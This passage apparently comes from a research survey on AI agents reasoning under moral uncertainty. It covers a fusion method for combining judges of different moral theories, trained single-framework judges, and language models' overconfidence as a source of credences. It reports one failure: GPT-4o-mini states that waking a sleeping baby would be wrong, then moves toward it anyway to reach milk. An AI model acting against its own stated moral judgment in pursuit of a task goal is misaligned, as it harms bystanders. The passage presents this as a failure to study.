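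The fusion method beat voting, taking the highest belief, and a plain average on most measures, but not on lane changes. This is weak evidence that it handles moral uncertainty well, because the researchers decided in advance that comforting babies and rescuing people were good, and measured how often the agent did these things. The plain average also doesn't fully test expected choiceworthiness, since it averages beliefs about actions and leaves out the stakes.

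Some of the failures came from the language model. GPT-4o-mini's output sometimes stated that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but the model still moved right to get closer to the milk. Moving up would have brought it just as close. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar situation better, and current models are far more capable than either. Dubey and colleagues recommend the system only for routine, low-stakes tasks, and leave a comparison with people's moral judgments for future work.

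A designer can also train a judge for each theory instead of prompting one. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to reason by one moral framework at a time, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with sample reasoning for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Better judges would improve the evaluations, but the designer would still need credences to combine them.

Language models don't yet seem to be a good source for those credences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models the option of flipping a coin when allocating scarce kidneys, and they expressed indecision much less often than people did. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that recent studies have found language models overconfident, whereas people show considerable uncertainty about moral dilemmas. If a designer used a model's confidence as a credence, the agent would probably be too sure of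 one theory and therefore underestimate the value of asking.
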